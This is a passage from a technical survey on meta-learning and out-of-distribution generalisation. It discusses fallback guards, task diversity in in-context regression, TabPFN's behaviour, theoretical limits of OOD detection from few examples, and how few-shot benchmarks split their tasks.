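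Early in a task the estimates are poor, and the network has to rely on its learned prior. With enough experience of every action, the estimates approach the true values, even on a task unlike any in training. The agent can then do well by always choosing the action with the highest estimate. The network learns during meta-training how far to rely on the estimates, rather than following a rule that switches from the prior to the estimates.

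Bhatia and colleagues compared RL³ with a strengthened version of RL² that uses a transformer. The first test was a set of slot machines with unknown probabilities of winning. When these probabilities came from a new distribution, RL³ won 434.9 times in 500 attempts and RL² won 430.2 times, with a standard error of 2.8 each, so the difference may be due to chance. The researchers included this easy problem mainly to check that the extra input does no harm.

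The second test used random environments with ten states and five actions. The OOD versions had less evenly spread transition probabilities. RL³ and RL² performed similarly with up to 500 steps per task. With more steps, RL³ kept improving while RL² got worse, leaving a significant gap on both familiar and OOD tasks.

The clearest results came from a grid of 13 by 13 squares, in which the agent had to reach a goal while avoiding obstacles and dangerous squares. Bhatia and colleagues changed one property at a time, such as the density of obstacles, the number of slippery squares or the position of the goal. RL³ scored significantly higher than the other agent on all five variations. Both agents did better than on the original grids when actions on ordinary squares no longer had random effects, but RL³ improved 80% more, probably because the value estimates then become accurate sooner. When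 Bhatia and colleagues added slippery squares, which make the outcome of an action less predictable, both agents lost about the same number of points.

RL³ was also clearly better on the original grids, so some of its lead on the variations comes from being a better agent overall, not from handling foreign tasks better. It also lacks the kind of guarantee a guard provides. The network trains only on familiar tasks, so it may learn to rely on its memory in situations where the value estimates would be the better guide on a foreign task. Grau-Moya and colleagues had a similar worry about their top-level policy. RL³ also assumes that the agent can observe the full state of its environment, and Bhatia and colleagues tested it only on problems with a limited number of discrete states.

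### What a guard needs

A guard first needs a loss it can measure. Labels are available throughout the training of a neural network, but a few-shot learner has to predict on queries whose labels it doesn't have. It can compare two methods on the support set, though both may fit five examples perfectly and disagree everywhere else. It could hold out one or two examples for the comparison, but that would leave fewer to learn from and give a very noisy measurement.

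The generic step must also require little computation. A learned optimizer already receives the gradient as input, so the SGD proposal adds almost no computation, and most of the extra work is measuring the losses. In reinforcement learning, the generic method can be far too slow to serve as a comparison, as the standard algorithm was on the navigation problem that Ajay and colleagues used for DiAMetR.

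A generic step is no use if it is harmful, however little compute it takes. Vítků and colleagues at first gave SGD too large a learning rate for convolutional networks, and the guarded run diverged as soon as it switched to the fallback. A guard only picks the better of two proposed steps, so it will accept a bad one if both are bad.

Finally, the system has to be able to discard a bad proposal. Software can copy a network's weights, try an update and restore the copy. A robot can't undo a fall, and a doctor can't give a patient two treatments and keep the better result. A guard can still work in such cases if it checks the proposal before it takes effect. Sambharya and colleagues use their learned optimizer to plan the flight of a small four-rotor drone. The optimizer only produces a plan, so a guard could compare that plan's objective value with that of a standard solver's plan before the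 motors respond, provided the model of the drone is accurate enough.

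## The view that broad training builds the fallback into the learner

A few-shot learner usually lacks the query labels that a guard would need. Some researchers think such a learner needs no external fallback if it trains on enough different tasks. A network can memorise a few dozen tasks, but with tens of thousands, learning a general method that solves them all may work better. The network would then apply that method to tasks outside its training distribution too, without having to detect them. Unlike tail-risk training, which gives rare tasks more weight, this approach relies only on the variety of tasks.

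Most of the evidence comes from linear regression, where researchers can calculate what an ideal specialist and an ideal generalist would predict and compare a trained network's predictions with both.

### The specialist and the generalist

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) made this comparison for transformers in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each task is a weight vector $w$, and each label is $w^\top x$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The network trains on $M$ tasks, $w^{(1)}$ to $w^{(M)}$.

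The ideal specialist assumes that these M tasks are the only ones that exist. It estimates w by averaging them, with more weight on those that fit the support set:

$$\hat w_{\text{dMMSE}} = \frac{\sum_{i} e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}\, w^{(i)}}{\sum_{i} e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}}, \qquad E_i = \sum_j \left(y_j - w^{(i)\top} x_j\right)^2$$

The name dMMSE stands for discrete minimum mean squared error. The ideal generalist assumes that w could be any vector from a standard normal distribution, which leads to ridge regression:

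$$\hat w_{\text{ridge}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

Here X contains the support inputs and y their labels.

Suppose the inputs are single numbers, the only training slopes are 1 and −1, and the noise variance is 0.25. A new task with slope 2 gives the points (1, 2) and (2, 4). The squared errors add up to 5 for slope 1 and 45 for slope −1, so dMMSE puts almost all its weight on slope 1 and predicts 3 at x = 3. Ridge regression estimates a slope of 1.90 and predicts 5.7, close to the correct 6. More examples would bring ridge regression closer, but dMMSE can never produce a slope above 1.

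dMMSE is more accurate than ridge regression on familiar tasks. Given one noisy point (1, 1.4) from a line of slope 1, dMMSE estimates a slope of 1.00, while ridge regression estimates 1.12.

### How many tasks are enough

Raventós and colleagues used tasks with eight weights and up to 16 examples, and varied M while keeping the total training data fixed. With up to 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like dMMSE, doing very well on those tasks and badly on new ones. With more training tasks, its behaviour moved towards that of ridge regression. At a large but finite number of training tasks, it was about as accurate as ridge regression on new tasks, while dMMSE was still much worse.

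They place the threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768), because the effect of further training reverses there. Training on more examples of the same tasks makes the network less like ridge regression just below the threshold and more like it above. dMMSE has the lowest possible training loss, so, surprisingly, the network does well on new tasks because it fails to minimise that loss.

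Doubling the number of weights to 16 and then 32 raised the threshold only to about 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶, although the space of possible tasks grows exponentially. The threshold was lower for a smaller transformer, between 2¹¹ and 2¹², and adding layers or width raised it. So a designer who switches to a larger model may need more varied tasks to get the same protection, at least up to some size, since widening the larger transformer had no further effect.

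Below the threshold, a fallback can appear during training and then disappear. The small networks first approached ridge regression, then moved away from it as they learned the training tasks more exactly. A designer who tested one early in training would have overestimated how well the final network copes with new tasks. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) also examines this temporary generalisation, and hypothesises a critical level of task diversity above which a network never goes on to memorise its tasks.

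However, Raventós and colleagues drew the new tasks from the same normal distribution as the training tasks. Their result shows that a network can infer the distribution behind a finite set of tasks, but not that it can handle tasks from a different one. When they drew the tasks from a Laplace distribution instead, the network learned the best predictor for that distribution. So even above the threshold, the network has a learned prior, though a wider one than below it.

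### Training on part of a sphere

*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) leaves a whole region of tasks out of training. Each task is a vector of length 1 in ten dimensions, so the tasks form the surface of a sphere. The training tasks lie within an angle φ of a fixed pole, and the test tasks can lie anywhere on the sphere. Each prompt contains 50 examples.

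When φ was below about 120°, the transformers did well on new tasks inside the training region but worse outside it. Above 120° they did about equally well everywhere, even near the opposite pole. With noisy labels, the transition moved to about 135°. Depth made no difference. Similar transitions occurred in a classification problem and in small nonlinear networks, at angles between 60° and 135°.

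The transformer's error on a task at 175° was low, which an ideal Bayesian learner could not match. Such a learner assigns no probability to tasks beyond 120°, because no training task lies there. Its estimate is therefore always at least 55° from a task at 175°, and its expected squared error there is at least 0.85.

But a 120° region is very wide. In ten dimensions it contains 94% of the sphere's surface, and a 135° region contains more than 99%. In three dimensions a 120° region contains only 75%, and the transition was still near 120°, so coverage alone doesn't explain the transition. Even so, this is evidence about filling a gap in broad training, and a designer rarely knows whether the training tasks cover most of the tasks users will bring.

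The number of tasks matters too. Goddard and colleagues trained 480 networks with different angles and between 4 and 2,048 tasks. With too few tasks, the networks memorised them and failed on everything else. With many tasks from a narrow region, they handled new tasks only within that region. They needed both many tasks and a wide region to do well on the far side of the sphere.

### Directions missing from training

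*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proves when a simplified transformer can fill such gaps. The transformer has a single layer of linear attention, and its training tasks come from one or more low-dimensional subspaces.

Suppose every training task lies either on the first axis or on the second, and never between them. The task (0.6, 0.8) then has zero probability in training. With enough examples, the optimal network's prediction nevertheless approaches

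$$\hat y = x^\top P w$$

where P projects w onto the span of all the training tasks, meaning everything that can be built by adding and scaling them. The vector (0.6, 0.8) is in that span, so the projection leaves it unchanged and the prediction is right. If all the training tasks had been on the first axis, P would turn the vector into (0.6, 0), and the expected squared error would be 0.64 however many examples the network received.

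For a single training subspace of dimension r and a test subspace at an angle θ to it, the error approaches $r\sin^2\theta + \sigma^2$. With r = 5 and no noise, that is 1.25 at 30° and 5 at 90°, where the model does no better than always predicting zero. Small GPT-2 models showed the same pattern, as did experiments with cosines and polynomials.

The guarantee for two subspaces requires long prompts. For r = 5, no noise and an error below 0.1, the theorem requires more than 539 examples, whereas least squares in the 20 dimensions used in the experiments is exact with only 20. The theorem gives a sufficient condition, so shorter prompts may also work, but 539 examples is far more than five labelled images.

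Two other theoretical results have similar limits. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) proves that training on diverse tasks makes the error negligible on a specially constructed task with zero training density. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) bounds the extra error on a shifted task distribution, but the bound is useful only if that distribution is close to the training one.

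The clearest evidence against this view comes from Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*. They trained transformers on regression problems with 20 input dimensions, but drew all the training inputs from a ten-dimensional subspace. Given enough examples, least squares works in any subspace, but the transformers, which worked in the training subspace, failed when inputs had components outside it. Restricting the regression weights instead of the inputs gave very similar results.

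Kwon and colleagues' formula predicts the failure with restricted weights, because ten directions were missing from the span. The formula is also compatible with Goddard and colleagues' success, since a wide region of the sphere includes large components in every direction. But spanning the space isn't always enough. Goddard and colleagues' transformers trained within 45° of the pole did clearly worse outside that region, even though it also spans all ten dimensions. The linear model therefore overestimates how well larger transformers generalize from narrow regions.

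Hill and colleagues also found that errors on familiar prompts were orders of magnitude larger than those of least squares. In *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?*, Liu, Grogan and colleagues found that the squared error plateaued at about 10⁻⁵, nine orders of magnitude worse than gradient descent. This suggests that the network approximates the standard algorithm instead of carrying it out. But an error of 10⁻⁵ would be harmless in most uses, so the failure outside the training subspace is the more serious objection to relying on a built-in fallback.

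### TabPFN on unusual tables

Hollmann and colleagues introduced TabPFN, a prior-fitted network for tabular data, in 2022. Its synthetic training data come from randomly generated causal models, so it is an example of very broad training that people use in practice. In *What exactly has TabPFN learned to do?*, McCarter (2025) tested it on data unlike the small tables it was designed for.

One dataset contained 57 tissue samples with 22,283 gene measurements each, while the first version of TabPFN was intended for at most 100 features. The task was to distinguish normal, biopsy and cancer samples. TabPFN, run on subsets of the features, clearly beat a support vector classifier and XGBoost, a popular method based on decision trees, and nearly matched logistic regression. It compared similarly with these methods when the test samples came from a laboratory batch that was missing from the training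 data. McCarter used default settings for every method because so few samples leave little data for tuning.

TabPFN was competitive on images, which he treated as rows of pixel values, when it had 30 or 100 training examples. It fell behind with more, and finished last on MNIST with 300 and with 1,000.

TabPFN behaved more strangely on very simple problems. McCarter gave it a red point at −1 and a green point at +1, then repeated only the red one. This raised the predicted probability of green on the positive side, which has no obvious justification. TabPFN also failed to pick up periodic patterns. Its predictions drifted towards 50% as the data included more cycles, so it used the data poorly but was not confidently wrong.

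McCarter repeated the tests on the second version, from 2025. Its prediction curves on the simple problems were bumpier, and it ran out of memory or time on every image and gene task except MNIST, where it rose to the middle of the ranking. It did remarkably well on parity, the task of deciding whether a row of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Given 127 of the 1,024 possible rows of length ten as examples, it was over 99% accurate on the rest. Changing any one digit reverses the answer, so it must be doing more than copying the nearest example. The result does not show whether its synthetic training data contained similar functions.

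In *Pre-trained Tabular Foundation Models as Versatile Summary Networks for Neural Posterior Estimation*, Pickens, Gohel and Satya (2026) used TabPFN for a purpose further from its training. They fed it the output of scientific simulators and used its internal representations to infer the simulators' parameters. The representations often contained good information about each parameter alone, but the method frequently missed how the parameters depend on one another, possibly because TabPFN is trained to predict one column at a time.

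### Whether more examples correct a wrong prior

A learner that starts with the wrong assumptions might still predict accurately after enough examples. Statisticians call a method consistent if its predictions approach the truth as the number of examples grows. Consistency is a weak fallback because it doesn't guarantee accuracy after five examples, but many standard methods have it under mild conditions.

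As the dataset grows, an exact Bayesian prediction converges, under certain conditions, to the closest approximation its prior allows. Nagler (2023), in *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, asks whether prior-fitted networks share this guarantee. They don't inherit it, because a network learns to imitate such predictions only up to the dataset sizes in its training, which were about 1,000 examples for the first TabPFN.

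Nagler splits the error into variance, which comes from the particular examples the network receives, and bias, which remains after averaging over all possible sets of examples. As the number of examples grows, variance disappears if the influence of each example shrinks fast enough, which attention ensures. Bias can disappear over a rich class of problems only if the predictor is local, meaning that in the limit only examples close to the query affect the prediction.

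Standard transformers aren't local. Suppose half the examples are near the query, half are far away, and attention gives each near example ten times the weight of each far one. The far examples then get 1/11 of the total weight, whether there are 100 examples or a million. Later layers may partly compensate, but they aren't guaranteed to.

In Nagler's simulation with five input features, TabPFN's variance kept falling as the dataset grew, but its bias stopped falling at about 1,000 examples. When he gave the network only the query's nearest neighbours, for example 60 out of 10,000, the bias continued to fall, though the variance was slightly higher. This improvement comes from a standard technique outside the network, which is some evidence against the view that broad training makes external methods unnecessary.

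Two papers add corrections for estimating causal effects. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) corrects the network's distribution for an average treatment effect. Under the paper's conditions, the corrected distribution's variance shrinks approximately as fast as that of an efficient standard estimator. *Debiased Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Amortized Bayesian Semi-Parametric Inference* (2026) bounds the worst-case error of a debiased estimator, but only over a class of data distributions tied to the prior. Neither result makes the network's individual predictions reliable on arbitrary tasks outside its training distribution.

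### One algorithm or two

A learner with a true built-in fallback would use its narrow prior on familiar tasks and a generic method on unfamiliar ones. Given few examples, it would beat least squares on familiar tasks and match it on unfamiliar ones. None of the regression experiments shows both results.

Goddard and colleagues' narrowly trained networks beat least squares on short prompts inside the training region but failed outside it. Their broadly trained networks performed much like least squares everywhere. Raventós and colleagues' networks above the threshold resembled ridge regression even on the training tasks, where dMMSE would have been more accurate. In both studies, the network seems to apply one algorithm to every task. Kwon and colleagues' linear model certainly does, because no prompt can change the projection P set in training.

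Average results could still hide the fact that a network has memorised some of its training tasks and uses a general method for the rest. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* therefore checks, for each training task, whether the network beats the general predictor. McCarter's tests can't show which algorithm TabPFN uses, because they only compare its results with those of other methods.

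Transformers can switch algorithms in principle. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) constructs transformers that approximate ridge regression and others that select an algorithm based on the examples. But *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) points out that a network that can express an algorithm may not learn it from data. Hill and colleagues found that familiar prompts produce activations with the same two main directions, while foreign prompts do not, and that this pattern is associated with low error. Their networks therefore contained the information needed to switch, but still failed on the foreign prompts.

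A designer can train a network to switch by mixing narrow and broad tasks. In the earlier example, suppose 90% of the training tasks have slope 1 or −1 and the other 10% have slopes drawn from a standard normal distribution. For the points (1, 2) and (2, 4), the correct Bayesian prediction assigns the broad family a probability of 99% and estimates a slope of 1.90, the same as ridge regression. For the points (1, 1) and (2, 2), it assigns the narrow family 97% and estimates a slope very close to 1. A network that learned this mixture perfectly would switch without a separate alarm and lose almost no accuracy on familiar tasks. But it would switch only to another family from its training, so it would still fit a straight line to points from a sine wave.

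## What a few examples can reveal about a task

A network that switches between families of tasks has to recognise the right family from the support set. LUMA, EBML and every other detector that decides before the first query arrives must also rely on the support set. Whether five or ten examples can be enough for even the best detector is partly a mathematical question, and some of the results are discouraging.

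### Two tasks with the same five examples

Suppose the support inputs are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the labels have no noise. One task is a familiar wave, sin x. Another is

$$g(x) = \sin x + 0.01\,x(x^2-1)(x^2-4)$$

The added polynomial is zero at all five inputs, so the two support sets are identical. At x = 4, however, the wave is −0.76 and g is 6.44.

A detector computes its score from the support set, so two tasks with the same support set get the same score, and any threshold flags both or neither. This holds whether the score is a likelihood, an energy, the disagreement of an ensemble, or the output of a network of any size. Randomizing the decision doesn't help either. If the detector raises an alarm with probability a on this support set, its false-alarm rate on the wave is a and its miss rate on g is 1 − a, so the two rates always add up to 1.

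The same construction gives every familiar task a foreign twin for any finite support set, but the twin has to be built around that set's inputs. If we fix g first and then draw five inputs at random between −5 and 5, they will usually expose it, because g diverges quickly from the wave beyond ±2. A task that departs from the wave on only a tenth of the input range is harder to catch. Five random inputs all miss that tenth 59% of the time, and fifty miss it 0.5% of the time. If the queries are also spread evenly, only a tenth of the predictions suffer. The problem is serious when the queries cluster in the part of the range that the support set missed.

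### Support sets that are merely similar

With noisy labels, two tasks rarely produce exactly the same support set, but they may produce similar ones. The total variation distance measures how far this goes. Bates and Tecchio (2024), in the lecture notes *6.S951 Modern Mathematical Statistics Fall 2024*, define it as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

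$$\text{TV}(P_0, P_1) = \sup_B |P_0(B) - P_1(B)|$$

Let P₀ be the distribution of support sets from familiar tasks and P₁ the distribution from foreign ones. A detector amounts to a set B of support sets that trigger the alarm. Its false-alarm rate is P₀(B) and its miss rate is 1 − P₁(B), so the two add up to 1 − (P₁(B) − P₀(B)). The bracket can't exceed the total variation distance, and therefore

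$$\text{false-alarm rate} + \text{miss rate} \ge 1 - \text{TV}(P_0, P_1)$$

Identical distributions have a distance of 0, which gives the sum of 1 from the previous example.

Suppose a foreign task shifts every label upwards by half a standard deviation of the noise, and the detector knows the familiar function, the noise and the exact shift. The best test subtracts the familiar function's values from the labels, averages the differences, and flags the task as foreign if the average is too high. With n examples, the expected averages for the familiar and foreign tasks are 0.5√n standard errors apart.

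| Examples | Total variation distance | Lowest possible sum of error rates | Foreign tasks caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 13% |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 30% |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 47% |
| 20 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 72% |
| 50 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 97% |

No detector can beat these figures, and a real one would do worse because it has less information. If the shift could go up or down, the usual two-sided test catches 20% of the foreign tasks with five examples and 94% with fifty. A detector without any information about the shift might use the negative log-likelihood of the labels under the familiar function. That score adds up the squared differences, so it ignores that the shift moves every label in the same direction. It catches only 11% with five examples and about 32% with fifty.

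A shift of half a standard deviation is small and would do little harm for many purposes. The second label from the broken line in the LUMA section was nine standard deviations from the prediction, so two examples were enough to detect it. The bound therefore rules out a detector that catches every foreign task, however subtle, but does not rule out detecting large departures from a few examples.

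### Why the improbable and the foreign come apart

The likelihood score did badly there because it wasn't designed for that shift. Likelihood scores can also rank tasks backwards, as the conditional neural process's score did on molecules, and experiments with images help explain why.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a generative model called Glow on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. The model gave a higher likelihood to images of house numbers, which it had not been trained on, than to new CIFAR-10 photographs. The house numbers took 2.389 bits per dimension and the photographs took 3.464, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Each image has 3,072 values, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image. Two other kinds of model also gave the house numbers a higher likelihood, and averaging five copies of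 Glow made almost no difference. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood.

Their explanation is that house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as the photographs but vary less around them. If the means are equal, the difference in average log-likelihood between a foreign distribution q and the training distribution p* is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Tr}\left\{\nabla^2 \log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*})\right\}$$

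where x₀ is the common mean and the Σ are covariances. Near a peak, the log-likelihood curves downwards, so the second derivatives are negative. Data with less variance than the training data then give a positive product and a higher likelihood. Nalisnick and colleagues confirmed this by turning images greyer, which moves pixel values towards the middle and raised the likelihood. The formula is a crude approximation, and they applied it in detail only to a restricted version of Glow.

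A likelihood alarm can rate a task as highly familiar even though training would almost never produce it. Suppose a learned prior gives each task 100 weights, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. The most probable single task has all its weights at zero and is completely flat, so the alarm would rate it as the most familiar task possible. But the squared length of a typical weight vector is about 100, give or take 14, so training would practically never produce a task like that. The effect is much weaker when the score depends on only five numerical labels, because five labels close to the prior mean are not that unusual. A score that also covers the pixels of five photographs is much more susceptible.

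*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found a related bias, in which simpler images get higher likelihoods. Correcting the score for complexity made the same models effective detectors. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that a classifier can be unsure about a familiar image, and that neither uncertainty nor distance in feature space is the same as being out of distribution.

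### Bad models or a bad score

Researchers disagree about what the reversed rankings mean. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed that familiar data lie in a typical set, which need not include the points of highest density. Their test flags inputs whose likelihood is unusually low or unusually high, and it handled several of the difficult image pairs. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, build another test on the same mismatch. If this explanation is right, even a perfect model of the training data could rate unfamiliar images as more probable, so better models wouldn't solve the problem.

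Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute these failures to errors in the models. They think it implausible that the true source of CIFAR-10 photographs would ever produce an image of a house number, so a perfect model would give such images a probability of zero. They admit that nobody can test this assumption.

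Their arithmetic shows that a small error is enough to make a model rate foreign images as more likely than familiar ones. Suppose familiar data are spread evenly over a million possible images, and there are 10,000 foreign ones. If a model wrongly moves 1% of its probability to the foreign images, spread evenly, each of them gets 0.01/10,000, or one in a million, while each familiar image keeps only 0.99 in a million. Yet the average NLL of familiar data rises only from 13.816 to 13.826, which a designer would hardly notice.

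So even on the more hopeful explanation, ordinary measures of model quality won't show whether the alarm works. Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit that holds whichever explanation is right. For practically any score of a single example, even one computed from a perfect model of the familiar data, some foreign distributions produce exactly the same spread of scores as the familiar one. On those distributions, the alarm is no better than guessing at any threshold.

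Their example uses points from a two-dimensional standard normal distribution, whose density depends only on the distance from the centre. The foreign source moves each point to a diagonal line and keeps its distance from the centre. Every score stays the same, although the line would be obvious in a plot of a hundred points. For waves, suppose the familiar tasks are A sin x + B cos x with independent standard normal A and B, and the foreign source keeps the same distribution of amplitudes but always sets A equal to B. The density of the coefficients can't distinguish the two sources, and neither can the typicality test, because it uses the same density.

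*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) extends the proof and shows that several foreign distributions can produce the same distribution of scores. A single score may therefore also fail to show which kind of shift has occurred.

### What a detector can learn without foreign examples

These proofs assume that a detector already exists, so they don't address whether training on familiar data can produce a good one. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, define detection as learnable if some algorithm, trained only on familiar examples, approaches the lowest risk any detector in its class can achieve as the number of examples grows. The algorithm must do so at a common rate for every permitted pair of familiar and foreign distributions.

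If every pair is permitted, this is impossible for any class that offers a real choice between detectors. One cause is overlap, where both sources can produce the same inputs. The best way to treat those inputs depends on how common foreign data are, which can't be learned from the training data.

Learning to detect unfamiliar inputs can fail even when the familiar and unfamiliar distributions don't overlap. A training set leaves most of the input space empty, and the familiar distribution might or might not extend into the gaps. Fang and colleagues prove that this failure is possible, and that without overlap, learning succeeds for detectors built from standard neural networks only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition because each pixel has finitely many values, but there are 256^3,072 possible 32 × 32 colour images, so meeting it gives little practical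 assurance. The extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024), adapts the theory to the usual evaluation measures. It keeps the impossibility theorems and the observation that their conditions may not hold in practice.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. They note that detectors often work reasonably well, and ask which properties of the data would explain this. They relax the definition of learnability so that the number of examples needed may differ from case to case. Even then, it isn't enough that familiar and foreign inputs don't overlap. But if they always lie more than a distance τ apart, a detector can work by accepting an input only if it lies within τ of a familiar example. This rule never accepts a foreign input. Its false alarms disappear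 as more examples fill the familiar region, and if that region has a limited size, the same number of examples is enough for all cases.

Assumptions other than a gap also work. One is that either density is smooth and the two regions don't overlap. Another is that the familiar region is convex and has a continuous distribution. Fang and colleagues had concluded that detection is learnable under suitable conditions when foreign data are clearly separated from familiar data, but may not be when the two are close.

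### From single inputs to whole tasks

These results concern single inputs, mostly images, so applying them to meta-learning takes some care. The argument of Zhang and colleagues works for any kind of example. A support set of fifty labelled points can count as one example, drawn from a distribution over support sets, and any score of it will again miss some foreign sources. In the learnability theorems, the number of familiar examples becomes the number of meta-training tasks.

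Overlap is probably normal for small support sets, because different functions with noisy labels can easily produce the same five points. This makes the impossibility theorems relevant, but "not learnable" means only that training can't be relied on to find the best possible detector, so some detectors may still be useful. The image experiments apply least here, since their numbers depend on particular models and datasets.

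A support set also has the advantage of coming with labels, unlike the single image that a detector of foreign images checks. In the broken-line example, both inputs were ordinary, and only the labels revealed that the task was outside the training distribution.

### Assuming that only some shifts occur

Defenders of detection can accept all these theorems and reply that nobody needs protection against every conceivable task. The 5-example test above rose from 11% to 30% because it was designed for the kind of task it had to detect. A designer who expects straight lines, or molecules of unfamiliar sizes, can choose a score sensitive to them.

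*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists the usual assumptions of this kind. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the rule from inputs to labels stays the same. Under label shift, the proportions of the labels change but the distribution of inputs for each label stays the same. Under concept shift, the rule itself changes. The book warns that people often name a shift without checking that the stability it assumes is believable. For instance, a monitor that assumes covariate shift can ignore the labels, and will then miss the broken line.

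The gap assumption of Garov and Chaudhuri needs similar scrutiny. EBML's tests included foreign waves with an amplitude of 4.2, only slightly above the training maximum of 4. A support set also shows only roughly where a task lies. Suppose familiar tasks are lines with a slope of 1, foreign tasks are lines with a slope of 1.5, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. At x = 1, the foreign slope shifts each label by half a standard deviation, so the best test with five such examples detects only 30% of the foreign tasks, even though the two slopes are clearly separate.

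### More examples, or better ones

More examples help as long as the task stays the same while someone collects and labels them. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2024) analyses how many independent examples it takes to tell two fully known distributions apart at given error rates. For the half-deviation shift, 44 examples are enough to catch 95% of foreign tasks with a 5% false-alarm rate. Halving the shift roughly quadruples this to 174, and a user who can supply that many labelled examples may not need a few-shot learner.

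Choosing the inputs well can be far more effective. In the two-slope example, taking the five labels at x = 4 instead of x = 1 makes each shift two standard deviations, and the best test then catches 99.8% of the foreign tasks. A single label at x = 4 would also have separated sin x from its twin. But this assumes that the learner can choose its examples and have them labeled, and that it knows where the candidate tasks differ. If the foreign task moves the whole line up by a constant, x = 4 is no better than x = 1.

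Even unlimited examples don't always show whether a task is foreign, because they reveal the task's function but not the source that produced it. Suppose familiar tasks differ in vertical position, with a spread of half a noise standard deviation, and foreign tasks have the same spread around a centre that is half a noise standard deviation higher. At a 5% false alarm rate, the best test catches 18% of the foreign tasks with five examples, 25% with fifty, and no more than 26% with any number. The familiar source could have produced many of the foreign tasks. A learned prior that covers those tasks may predict them well, in which case missing them does little damage.

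### Testing for harm instead

That suggests testing whether the predictions will be wrong instead of asking where a task came from. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) develops a theory of such tests for classifiers. The learner gets labelled training data and unlabelled test inputs. It must either reject or return a classifier whose error on the test distribution is low with high probability. To prevent it from rejecting everything, it must also accept, with high probability, when the test inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs.

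One of their methods uses an idea from active learning: it looks at the inputs on which the remaining plausible classifiers disagree. Suppose the correct classifier divides a plane by a line through the origin, and the training data determine the line's direction to within one degree either way. Then only points in two narrow wedges, covering four of the 360 degrees, are in doubt. If the test inputs lie in the same directions as the training inputs but ten times further from the origin, about 1% of them fall in the wedges and the learner accepts, although a novelty detector would flag them. If half of the test inputs fall in the wedges, the learner rejects.

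Certifying low error can also take fewer samples than testing for novelty, since checking whether two distributions are close can require a number of samples that grows exponentially with the dimension. Klivans and colleagues give efficient algorithms for several classes of classifier, including decision trees, when the training inputs follow a Gaussian or uniform distribution. For some other classes, they prove that certifying low error takes far longer than learning without a distribution shift.

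These algorithms assume nothing about the test inputs, but their guarantee depends on the labels, because some classifier in the chosen class has to do well on both the training and the test distribution. If the best combined error of any classifier in that class is λ, no algorithm of this kind can guarantee an error below a constant multiple of λ. Unlabelled inputs can't reveal that the rule for labelling them has changed.

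In few-shot learning, such a test would treat the support set as the training data and the queries as the test inputs, so it could detect queries that drift away from the support set. The class of functions is hard to choose, though. If it contains only waves of one frequency, the five noiseless points from the first example determine the wave completely, and the test accepts a prediction of −0.76 at x = 4 when the right answer is 6.44. If it also contains waves with any multiple of that polynomial added, the test has to reject a query at x = 4 even when the task is sin x.

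## How reliable the detectors are outside their own tests

Published detectors usually have excellent scores. LUMA's AUROC was nearly perfect on curves, and EBML's FPR95 on molecules was only 1.4%. But each score comes from one test on foreign tasks that the researchers picked, and a designer needs to know how well the detector would work on tasks that nobody has labelled yet.

A detector's score in one test may not predict its score in another. The conditional neural process, which Park and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both used as a baseline, had an AUROC of 0.999 in one test and 0.173 in another.

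### Where a benchmark draws the line

Part of the problem is that researchers disagree about which tasks count as familiar. *Two Sides of Meta-Learning Evaluation* (Setlur, Li and Smith, 2021) argues that most few-shot image benchmarks already test on unfamiliar tasks, although much meta-learning theory assumes familiar ones. In miniImageNet, for instance, the training tasks use 64 classes and the test tasks use 20 others.

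The training and test tasks must come from different sources. Suppose a single source made each task by picking five classes at random from a pool. If the pool held about a hundred classes, 1,000 training tasks would almost certainly use all of them and leave none for the test. If it held 100,000, the training tasks would use about 4,900 classes, not 64. Splitting the classes at random doesn't change this, because the meta-learner's unit of training is the task. A test on familiar tasks needs a random split of tasks, as in a handwriting dataset where each task is one writer and the researchers divide 3,500 writers at random.

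By this standard, a task with five new bird species is outside the training distribution of a learner that trained on other birds. Setlur and colleagues note that Lee and colleagues (2020) count such a task as in-distribution because the new classes come from the same dataset as the training classes.

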